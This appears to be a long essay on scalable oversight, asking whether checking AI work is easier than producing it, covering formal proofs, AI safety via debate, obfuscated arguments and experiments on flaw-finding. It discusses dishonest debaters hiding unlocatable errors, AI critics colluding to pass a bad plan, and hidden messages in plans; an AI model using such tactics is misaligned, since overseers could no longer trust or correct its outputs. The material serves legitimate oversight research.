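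But soundness alone is easy to achieve. As Cousot and colleagues note, a verifier that always answers "don't know" is sound. Likewise, an evaluator who refuses every solution never accepts a flawed one but gets no work done, so refusal is useful only if some good candidates pass.

Refusing hard-to-check solutions also requires a check that almost never passes bad ones. Suppose one proposal in ten is good, and a reviewer accepts a fifth of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals she accepts 20 good ones and nine bad ones, so almost a third of what she accepts is bad. Asking for more proposals gives her more of both in the same proportion. If a stricter rule accepts one in 20 good proposals and one in 10,000 bad ones, then out of 100,000 proposals she accepts 500 good ones and nine bad ones. She refuses 95% of the good proposals, but that matters little if an AI system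 can easily write more.

Leike made this argument when discussing his plan for an automated alignment researcher. He wrote that accepting no bad proposals matters much more than recognising all the good ones, because computing power can make up for the good ones the evaluator misses. He thought people were unlikely to reach that standard unaided. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says people would find it really difficult to evaluate an entire code base written by a language model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. He claims that evaluation is easier than generation, but not that it is easy.

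Refusal protects people from solutions they know they can't judge, but not from solutions they wrongly think they can judge. Wentworth's adversary would offer a program that seems obviously to halt but doesn't. The reply to him is that people should demand more than a feeling that the program obviously halts.

### Solutions that carry their own check

One commenter on the halting post thought Wentworth's example lacked any support from the program's supplier for the claim that it halts. Another distinguished two tasks that people call verification. Deciding whether a program computes a certain function is impossible in general, but checking whether a given text proves that it does is easy. An evaluator who asks for both the program and a proof only has to check the proof, and she can send back any proof that is too hard to follow.

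In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University turned this idea into a working method called proof-carrying code. A computer that accepts programs from strangers publishes its safety rules, for example that a program may read only the memory assigned to it. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the rules, and the computer checks the proof with a small program of its own before running the supplier's code. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rules, so nobody needs to trust the supplier.

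Proof languages such as Lean do the same for mathematics. Each step of a formal proof has to follow from earlier steps or definitions by one of a fixed set of rules, and a program called the kernel checks every step. As with a completed sudoku, every kind of error to look for is known in advance. If no step fails, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, provided the kernel works. This is why mathematicians could settle the status of Alpöge's map by the next morning.

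A journal's referees spent several years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and couldn't check all of it. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Hales announced the proof in 1998, and it combined a long written argument with a large amount of computer calculation. The referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then organised a project to write the whole proof in a form that a machine could check, and the team finished in 2014.

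A simpler way to make solutions easy to check is to restrict their form. Websites that accept only a simplified notation instead of raw HTML do this, in effect refusing a whole class of candidates in advance. A similar rule for programs would require every loop to run a number of times fixed before it begins. Such programs always halt, and a checker can enforce the rule just by looking at how each loop starts.

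### Spreading a flaw through the whole proof

Some proofs are so long that we might want to check only a sample of the steps, even with a computer. This works badly for an ordinary proof. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, ten steps picked at random include it only 1% of the time.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, removes this difficulty for formal proofs. Under the theorem, one can rewrite any formal proof in a longer format that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen symbols, and that number stays the same however long the proof is. The rewritten version of a correct proof always passes the test, while anything the proposer submits for a false claim fails at least half the time. The chance that a false claim passes ten independent tests is therefore at most 1 in 1,024.

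The format spreads any error over the whole text. For the four digits 1011, the record has 16 entries, one for each possible selection of the four positions, including the empty one. Each entry records whether the selected positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. Changing the third digit, which gives 1001, changes the entry for every selection that includes the third position, which is eight of the 16. In general, the records of any two different strings of the same length disagree in exactly half their entries. A checker who compares one random entry of the two records therefore notices the difference half the time, whatever the length of the strings. If the strings differ in only one digit, comparing them directly at one random position shows the difference a quarter of the time for four digits, and only once in 1,000 tries for 1,000 digits.

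A dishonest proposer might submit a record that belongs to no string, so the checker also tests whether its entries are consistent with each other. She picks two selections at random and looks up their entries, along with the entry for a third selection made of the positions in exactly one of the first two. The third entry must be "odd" if exactly one of the other entries is "odd", and "even" otherwise. A record that is far from every genuine one often fails this test. The 16-entry format is impractical for real proofs because the record doubles in length with each extra digit, so the theorem depends on more compact codes that have a similar effect.

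This could help factored cognition, since a worker who reads a handful of symbols could take part in checking a proof of any length. But the proposer needs a complete formal proof to rewrite, so the theorem doesn't make proofs easier to find. He also has to commit to the text before the checker chooses where to look. From a failed test, the checker learns that something is wrong but not what, so she can refuse a candidate but gets little help in repairing it. The theorem also applies only to claims that someone can state formally, which excludes most plans and designs.

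### What refusal costs

An evaluator who refuses hard-to-check solutions may refuse some of the best ones. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, they permanently give up a large share of what the system could do for them. He also expects this policy to be a competitive disadvantage, since a company or country that insists on understanding everything may fall behind one that doesn't.

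Complexity theory gives a reason to think that asking for proofs won't always avoid the loss. Many candidates have to work in every case, like the delivery plan that must cope with any combination of closed roads, and evaluating them is a coNP problem. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, then whatever system of proofs the evaluator adopts, some correct candidates have no short proof that she could check quickly. The theory doesn't show how many useful plans lack such a proof.

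Restricted formats also exclude some good solutions. The standard example is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. A program that always halts can compute it, but not if the number of times each loop runs must be set before the loop starts. Few people need to compute this function, so excluding it does little harm.

For some properties, it is hard to see what the proposer could attach to show that a solution has them. A commenter on the halting post gave the example of a plan that must not contain a hidden message. Even if the plan contains no message, that is hard to verify by looking at it. Anyone who can read a hidden message can show it to everyone, but an honest proposer has no comparable way to show that there is none. She could submit the plan in a plainer form with less room for a message, but that brings back the drawback of a restricted format.

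Writing proofs also takes work. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that designing and writing it had taken a little over two person-years. Proving that the code did what its specification required took about 20, including work on general tools that other projects could reuse. When an AI system produces the proof, this effort becomes computing time, which may make it practical to require proofs routinely. Either way, generating a solution now includes writing its proof, so evaluation becomes easier by comparison partly because generation has become harder.

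### Proving the wrong statement

A formal proof guarantees only the statement that someone wrote down. For the earlier program that should return the median of a list but wrongly returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, a supplier might formalise the requirement as "at least half the numbers are no larger than the result, and at least half are no smaller". The result 3 satisfies this, because three of the numbers are no larger than 3 and two are no smaller. The faulty program satisfies it on every list, so the supplier could attach a correct proof, and an evaluator who trusted it would accept the program. The proof checker can't detect that the specification is wrong.

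A 2025 case from mathematics shows that this happens to experts. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which other people have collected on a website. Number 124 concerns sets of whole numbers, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each number d in the set, add up to at least 1. The set 3, 4 and 7 qualifies because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the numbers in the set, using each power of each number at most once. In a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had asked about a harder version, which leaves out small powers such as 3⁰ = 1 and requires that no factor larger than 1 divides every number in the set. Two later papers by Erdős dropped these conditions.

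In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the listed version to Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI system from the company Harmonic, which produced a complete proof in Lean. The proof is correct, but the problem is easy. With the ones included, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Each is at most one more than the sum of those before it. The numbers before 7 add up to 10, for example, and those before 16 add up to 26. Whenever a list starting with 1 has this property, you can make every whole number by adding some of its members, and the condition on the fractions guarantees the property for all such sets. Without the ones, the list starts at 3 and the argument does not apply. That harder version remained open, and apparently nobody had noticed how easy the listed version was until the proof appeared.

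The evaluator therefore looks for flaws in the statement instead of the proof. This saves work when the statement is much shorter than the solution. Keller's conjecture can be stated in a few lines, and the Kepler conjecture in not many more once the density of an arrangement has been defined. For software the saving can be much smaller. The specification of seL4 ran to almost 5,000 lines of formal text, compared with 8,700 lines of C code, and somebody had to judge whether it described the kernel people wanted. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly, so any of these could still contain a flaw.

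For some requirements, nobody knows how to write the statement. A reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggested having AI systems attach proofs to the alignment research people delegate to them. Another comment in the same discussion describes an AI system that proves mathematically that a particular refrigerator is the best choice for the buyer according to her long-term values. She could check every step and still not know whether to buy it, because the proof has to start from assumptions about her values, and she doesn't understand her values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right.

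## The view that an equally capable critic can do the searching

Christiano's reply to Wentworth about hidden weaknesses in code suggests that if people can quite easily confirm a correctly reported security hole, they can leave the search for flaws to a critic, such as a second AI system as capable as the one that wrote the code.

For example, a reviewer could spend a week reading the 10,000 lines of code behind a login page and miss the one that lets strangers in, yet she could confirm the flaw in seconds if a critic told her which symbols to type into the name field. Leike said in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that he would likewise find it much easier to judge a bug that a second model had pointed out than to find it himself.

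The idea also applies to legislation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory behind such schemes, gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him great power. He did this with a few key phrases that the legislators who voted for the laws didn't notice. A rival drafter as skilled as Moses could have shown them where to look.

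Christiano challenged his opponents to produce software with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth replied that such counterexamples would be hard to recognise, so people would rarely notice them even if they were common. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, and one can look for vulnerabilities that take an hour, ten hours or 100 hours to confirm. With software, a critic whose explanation nobody can follow can also prove the flaw exists by breaking in. Such a demonstration works for a login page, but not for a flaw that people can't safely demonstrate, such as one in a plan for containing an epidemic.

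### Criticising the criticism

A critic may report a flaw that turns out not to be one. Suppose the delivery company's plan for 80 roads also lets a dispatcher hire one extra van each morning from a list of 50. A debate about the plan then has three moves:

1. The proposer puts forward the plan.
2. The critic objects that some deliveries arrive late when roads 7 and 19 are closed.
3. The proposer answers that they arrive on time if the dispatcher hires van 12, which starts on the far side of the bridge.

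The judge simulates a single morning with those two roads closed and van 12 on the road. The proposer wins if every delivery arrives on time, and otherwise the critic wins. If the plan is good, then for any closure the critic names, the proposer can pick a van that is enough. If it is bad, the critic can name a closure for which none of the 50 vans is enough. So if both play perfectly, one simulation gives the same result as trying all 6 × 10²⁵ combinations of closures and vans.

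Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems with zero-sum games of this kind. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. After training, people could use the systems' opening answers without holding a debate, because the systems would have learned to give answers that survive one.

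The judge should let the debate continue even after she feels sure. In the 2018 paper's example, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have changed her mind after each remark. The debate ends when a debater has nothing left to say that could change her mind again.

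Each extra move allows the judge to settle harder problems. With no help she can settle problems in P. With one move, in which a proposer gives her a certificate, she can settle problems in NP. With two moves she can settle problems in Σ₂ᵖ, such as whether some production plan works under all price scenarios. If the number of moves can grow as fast as some fixed power of the problem's size, she can settle every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the computation takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the memory for the next, but exploring them all may take longer than the age of the universe.

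A small example shows how little work the judge has to do. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose the proposer claims there are seven. She must split this count between the numbers 0 to 7 and 8 to 15, and she says four and three. The critic knows that the upper half has only two primes, so he challenges that half. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. He challenges the second group, and she claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. He challenges the last pair, so she has to name a prime in it, and she says 15. The judge can reject her claim by checking three small sums and dividing 15 by 3.

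For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes 100 divisions instead of four, and the judge still only has to add numbers and check whether one number is prime. But the critic has to know, at every stage, which of the two counts is false.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In its scheme, the proposer writes out a whole computation as a network of simple logical operations and gives the result of each. The critic names one operation whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. To check this objection, the judge reads the operation's number, its claimed result and its two inputs. With a million operations, the number takes 20 bits and the other three items take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. With a trillion operations, the total is 43.

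They prove that this kind of reading is enough for every problem in PSPACE, and that the number of bits the judge must read grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. (Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows some fixed advice for each input length.) No scheme can do much better. A judge who reads 20 bits can consult at most about a million different places across all possible debates, so she needs to read about 20 bits for any question whose answer can depend on each of a million input bits.

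All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their comparison with complexity classes an analogy. They said that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that only experiments can test whether it is.

### An error that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often keep an equally capable opponent from finding the flaw in their argument. They had been running debates between people about physics problems, and had changed the rules several times to stop evasive and ambiguous answers. One strategy still worked after every change: the dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a fatal error, and nobody, including that debater, can tell where the error is. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

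Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. The critic must name a step for the judge to check. He can only guess, so 999 times out of 1,000 he names a true step and loses.

The judge could believe a critic who says that there is an error somewhere, but then a dishonest critic could defeat any honest 1,000-step argument by making the same claim. The two debates look the same to the judge because in both, one side calls the argument sound, the other calls it flawed, and the step she checks turns out to be true. If she instead rules by the step she checks, debate is a poor training signal, because an honest proposer wins every time and one who hides a false step among the 1,000 wins 99.9% of the time.

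People can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest proposer can claim that it is prime, divide the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 intervals, and claim of each interval that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the intervals. A critic who could always pick the right interval could keep dividing it into 1,000 and find the prime after about 103 rounds. So winning the debate is as hard as factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

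Such arguments are also easy to build in pure logic. To defend a false claim X, the proposer picks some statement Y that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. She then makes two claims:

- If Y is true, then X is true.
- If the previous claim is true, then X is true.

The claims "if Y, then X" and "if not Y, then X" together prove X. An "if" claim is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So if X is false, the first claim is false when Y is true, and the second is false when Y is false. Nobody can tell which claim is false without knowing whether Y is true. The proposer can then defend both claims in the same way, using new statements in place of Y. A true claim splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and if X is false, exactly one of them is false.

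In the physics debates, the dishonest side used sub-claims that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being true if the answer was wrong. Honest arguments didn't look very different. In one example, the honest side wrote more than 20 claims, and only one branch reached a question the judge could decide. In some places, the judge would have had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

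They don't think RSA-2048 would defeat debate, since the honest side could probably persuade the judge that checking its proof is much easier than factoring the number. Likewise, a critic with Alpöge's map could defeat any of the old "proofs" of the Jacobian conjecture in three variables without knowing which step was wrong. The problem arises when the critic's reasons for disbelief are too long to check, or when he can't put them into steps. An experienced physicist may correctly judge that an answer is wrong because she has seen many similar problems, and still have no short argument that a layperson could follow.

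Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust debate on little more than problems in the class MA. A yes-answer to such a problem has a short proof that a judge using random numbers can check quickly, with a small chance of error. Many theorists expect MA to be no larger than NP. If so, and if debaters can only do quick computations, debate adds almost nothing to an ordinary certificate.

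This is Wentworth's objection applied to the critic instead of the judge. The judge could confirm the bad step at once if someone pointed it out, but the critic fails to find it despite being as capable as the proposer, because writing an argument that is hard to search for flaws can take much less ability than searching it.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to forbid steps that the critic can't judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give both debaters limited computing power and treat the task as a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. Their protocol has three steps:

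1. The proposer carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting what a human would answer wherever the instructions call for judgement.
2. The critic names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question.

The team's later post applies this to a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the AI system to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, which requires a judgement about each study. Checking every judgement would take the researcher as long as doing the review. In the debate, a critic names one study that the proposer should have left out, and a human looks only at that study.

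This deals with the argument of 1,000 steps, because each step is now small enough for a human to judge and the critic can predict human judgements as well as the proposer can. The critic searches all 1,000 steps and names the false one, so the judge checks only that step. The search takes roughly as much work as writing the argument did. Under the theorem, the honest side needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than the task itself, even if the dishonest side uses far more. The number of questions to humans stays the same however long the task is. A more elaborate version of the protocol allows for human answers that vary from one time to the next.

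The protocol requires an argument short enough to write out in steps a human can judge, and often there may not be one. An AI system may reach an answer by shortcuts it learned from an enormous amount of data, and an explanation without them could be far longer. If the system takes 1,000 shortcut steps and a human needs 1,000 small steps to follow each one, the full argument has a million steps. The debaters could write out only 2,000 steps if the critic named one shortcut step and the proposer spelled out just that one, but if neither debater knows which shortcut step is false, the critic again has to guess which one to name.

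*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for the critic to show that the proposer is bluffing. For RSA-2048, the critic could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of the proposer, one that hasn't seen the debate, which intervals contain factors of the result. He knows the answer, so he can catch it making things up. This requires creating a hard question together with its answer, and for some puzzles based on cryptographic functions, producing even one such pair is hard. A reader added that the fresh copy could simply say it doesn't know.

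### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits her claim into sub-claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with that sub-claim until they reach a question small enough for a human to answer. If the human's answer lies on the side the prover predicted, she gains the difference between the answer (1 for true, 0 for false) and the estimator's probability; otherwise she loses that difference. She can also earn or lose points along the way when the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

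If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error that nobody can locate, the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true but is certain that one is false, so the argument fails. Suppose the prover picks a step at random and says that 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 if the step is true, which happens 999 times in 1,000, and loses 0.999 if it is false, so her average gain is zero. Even if she knows that a particular step is true, she gains only 0.001 by challenging its estimate. So when neither side can find the flaw, the prover loses, whereas under the old rules the critic lost.

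The estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover to find good probabilities. In the proof, he repeatedly tests his estimates against the prover's strategy and adjusts them until she can no longer, on average, tell them from the truth. But the computation he needs grows steeply with q, the number of sub-claims in each split. The formula contains a factor of 2³𐞥, which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The 1,000-way split above is therefore only an illustration, and a real debate would need several rounds of small splits.

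A dishonest estimator can give the same 99.9% when all 1,000 steps are true. The honest prover then gains 0.001 whichever step she picks, hardly more than the dishonest prover got. So the protocol can reward honest provers properly only if their arguments don't depend on every step. The precise condition is called ρ-stability. Suppose some of the true answers to the sub-claims are changed at random, so that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and every way of making the changes.

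For the chain of 1,000 steps, changing one step picked at random makes each step wrong with probability 1/1,000 and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000. Now suppose the claim is that most of 300 studies find a drug effective, and 200 of them do. At least 50 of those 200 must be overturned to make the claim false. Overturning 50 at random makes each supporting study wrong with probability 1/4 and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

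| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one random check exposes a false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, all of them necessary | 1 | 1,000 | at least 0.1% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 200 of 300 studies support the claim | 50 | 4 | at least 25% |

An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. The estimator can still defeat false claims, but he can also defeat true claims whose only arguments are unstable. An honest prover has to find one stable argument and know the answers to all its sub-claims. The authors think this is reasonable where each piece of evidence rests on imprecise human judgement. But it excludes much careful reasoning, including ordinary mathematical proofs, which usually fail if any step does.

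The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error and became co-authors of the corrected version, which is dated July 2026, 13 months after the original.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. When the proposer splits a claim, the critic can show that the split is too sensitive, as with 50 papers out of 99, and then the proposer loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities he can compute from the structure of the argument. If the proposer falsely says that two-thirds of the papers support her, at least a quarter of those she counts don't, so each random check has at least a 25% chance of catching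 her. Ten checks catch her about 94% of the time.

When the argument has several levels, the critic must pick a false sub-claim at each one. With five levels and ρ = 4, the critic reaches a false claim at the bottom level with probability at least 1/1,024, so about 5,000 debates would give a 99% chance of finding one. If each claim rests on 99 others, the full argument has 9.5 billion claims at that level. Their guarantee holds for every individual question, while the 2025 protocol guarantees success only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's.

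They also prove that this is the best anyone can do if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for it or predict it case by case. Any such protocol needs about ρ^d queries for an argument with d levels, so a single-level argument with 1,000 necessary steps needs roughly 1,000. To do better, a protocol would have to use some further knowledge of how people judge. The theorem supports Wentworth's side for brittle arguments, since in this model nobody can avoid going through more or less the whole argument. For arguments with a lot of independent support, checking a small sample is enough.

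### When the critic finds nothing

All of this helps most when the critic reports something. A commenter asked Christiano what happens once people have fixed each problem the AI system points out and it reports no more, since they still have to decide whether to use the code. In the theory of debate, the critic's silence would settle the question, because a perfect critic trying to win would have named any flaw that existed, but a trained system may be silent because it missed the flaw.

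Part of Christiano's answer is that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not certainty. This is plausible when people delegate many tasks and can penalise a producer who cheats, but it doesn't address Wentworth's worry about a single fatal flaw.

A critic as capable as the proposer may also fail in the same places. The easiest one to find is another copy of the same model, which learned from the same data and may overlook the same road or frost-weakened bridge. The critic may have a reason to ignore the flaw if both AI systems benefit from the bad plan, because each could then gain more by letting it pass than by winning the argument. Training each to beat the other is supposed to prevent this, but the theorems assume that the debaters play to win and don't show that training will produce such debaters.

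Some flaws also depend on facts that neither debater can show the judge. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

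## Do people and models find flaws more easily than they solve problems?

Debate protects people only if the critic finds the flaw, and only experiments can show how often real people and trained models do. In a good experiment, the same people or models would try to solve each problem and also look for the flaw in somebody else's wrong solution to it. Researchers could then compare success rates and effort on the two tasks.

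Few studies test both flaw-finding and problem-solving. Most test only flaw-finding, by collecting solutions with known flaws and counting how many of those flaws people or models find. The share they find is called recall. High recall means little by itself, because a critic who objects to every line never misses a flaw. Researchers therefore also count false alarms, which are reported flaws that aren't real.

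### Errors planted in manuscripts

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. One in ten found four or more, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from referees, or asking referees to sign their reports, made no real difference to how many they found.

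*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 of the journal's referees. Each of the three test papers contained nine major and five minor errors. On average, referees found 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training helped only slightly.

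In the medical trials, referees found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. By Leike's figures for NeurIPS, four reviews take about 1% of the work of writing a paper, and the trials suggest how much reviews done with so little work miss. Four referees who each caught 29% of the errors would together catch about 75% if every error were equally easy to notice and referees missed errors independently. The real total would be lower, because many referees notice some errors and hardly any notice others.

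Neither trial shows that finding errors is harder than avoiding them, because the referees did not write papers of their own. A referee who overlooks poor randomisation in someone else's trial may still randomise her own properly. Some referees may also have noticed errors but thought them too minor to mention.

Length can't explain every disagreement. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a proof of a few lines from undergraduate calculus. It derived the integral of 1/x from the formula for the integral of xᵏ by letting k approach −1, without justifying that step. About a quarter accepted the proof and the rest rejected it. Most of those who accepted it kept their view after reading an objection from other mathematicians. The mathematicians seem to have disagreed more about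 whether the gap counted as a flaw than about what the proof contained.

### One step per judge

Ought hoped that evaluating work would be easier to split into small tasks than doing it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that participants first tried to break down whole tasks, but anything interesting required extremely large trees of work. In March 2019 Ought switched to having them break down the evaluation of finished answers.

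In these experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of a music review thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, another judge had to choose between the two experts' replies in the same way, and could also ask questions. The experts could mislead the judges but could not misquote the review.

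The evaluation trees grew very large too. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, as in debate. Ought also found that participants rarely came up with good ways to break a question down, and its own staff had difficulty with this too. It concluded that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably.

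The 2020 experiment with claim trees avoided this difficulty by having an expert write out the whole argument beforehand. The expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with sub-claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge then saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold.

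Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges assessed the steps of the argument, the procedure rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, a recall of 96%, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the strict settings behind this result after seeing the data. A step failed if roughly the most sceptical of its judges thought it less than 23% likely to be true. Under another setting, a step passed only if about three-quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false, and the procedure then accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

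In eight of those nine mistakes, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims correctly reported that he stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them showed that he was excited about the politics spreading, and in fact he was praising the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations and so had no way to point out what the argument lacked.

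Anyone allowed to read the page-long review could probably have judged the claim in a few minutes. For this task, checking in small steps was harder than doing it all at once. The experiment doesn't show that this is true in general, because the judges varied widely, Ought's own staff wrote the claims, and the arguments had at most two levels, which left little room for a better decomposition.

### Breaking wrong programs

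*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) came closest to comparing solving with searching for flaws on the same problems. It used Codeforces, a programming contest website where a program must give the right output for every permitted input. Many wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs. Suppose the task is to pay an amount with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4. A program that always takes the largest coin that fits is right for every amount from 1 to 5. For 6, it pays 4, 1 and 1, although two 3s would do. So 6 is a counterexample, and a computer can confirm it by running a correct program on the same input.

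The REFUTE benchmark has 324 wrong programs, each for a different problem. Where possible, the programs chosen had passed all the organisers' tests before another contestant broke them. A model receives the problem and the wrong program and has to write a script that prints an input on which the program fails. Because a computer checks the result, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as a flaw. The task is a little easier than ordinary evaluation, since the model can assume that a flaw exists.

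| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Wrong programs it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 2.2–4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4–3.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 4.6–8.6% |
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 6.8–9.3% |

The ranges cover several set-ups, including some in which the model could run code and try again. The absolute figures are out of date, because the models date from late 2024 and early 2025 and later ones are much better programmers. The comparison between the columns is more interesting, since the strongest model could probably solve about half the problems but broke fewer than one in ten of the wrong programs.

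The first column is an estimate because Sinha and colleagues didn't have the models solve the problems. Codeforces rates contestants and problems on one scale, so a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. Sinha and colleagues converted each model's reported rating into a chance of solving each problem, then averaged those chances.

They also chose incorrect programs with subtle errors, while the problems only had to be above a minimum difficulty. They dropped 58 programs that failed on random inputs, even when the model that generated the inputs hadn't seen the program. If o3-mini had broken all 58, the share of programs it broke would have risen to about 23%, still less than half its estimated solving rate. This adjustment doesn't correct for their preference for programs that had already passed many tests, so the gap may be smaller for typical incorrect programs.

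Giving o3-mini a correct solution barely helped it find where other programs went wrong. It broke 9.3% of the programs with the solution and 8.6% without it. This counts against the idea that someone who can solve a problem can also evaluate other solutions to it.

Random search worked better when the model didn't have to supply the right answers itself. In one test, models wrote a generator of random inputs and a slow but simple reference program, then looked for inputs on which the reference and the wrong program disagreed. About 35% of these attempts ended in a false counterexample, mostly because the reference program was also wrong. When a correct program replaced the reference, DeepSeek-V3 found counterexamples to 15.1% of the wrong programs, more than the share of problems it could solve. A reviewer seldom has a correct program to compare with, and if she had one, she might use it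 instead of the proposed one.

### Naming the error

A reviewer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, so *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a reviewer can tell that a solution is flawed and whether she can name the flaw that experts found. Its five datasets contain long solutions with errors marked by specialists, and they cover medicine, science and mathematics, programming, law, and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar.

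On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at naming the error. Another language model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, and its judgement could account for some of the gap. Still, a study that only counts correct verdicts may overstate how well a model finds flaws, since the model can reject a solution just because its answer looks unlikely.

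The human results varied widely. Programmers hired to check short programs recognised 98% of the faulty ones. Most of the bugs came from a language model told to insert them, and the programmers could test the code. For medical questions, Recchia and colleagues picked mostly cases where GPT-4 had argued for a wrong answer. A single clinician accepted 92% of the sound answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones, and named the same problem as the reference expert in 34% of the flawed ones.

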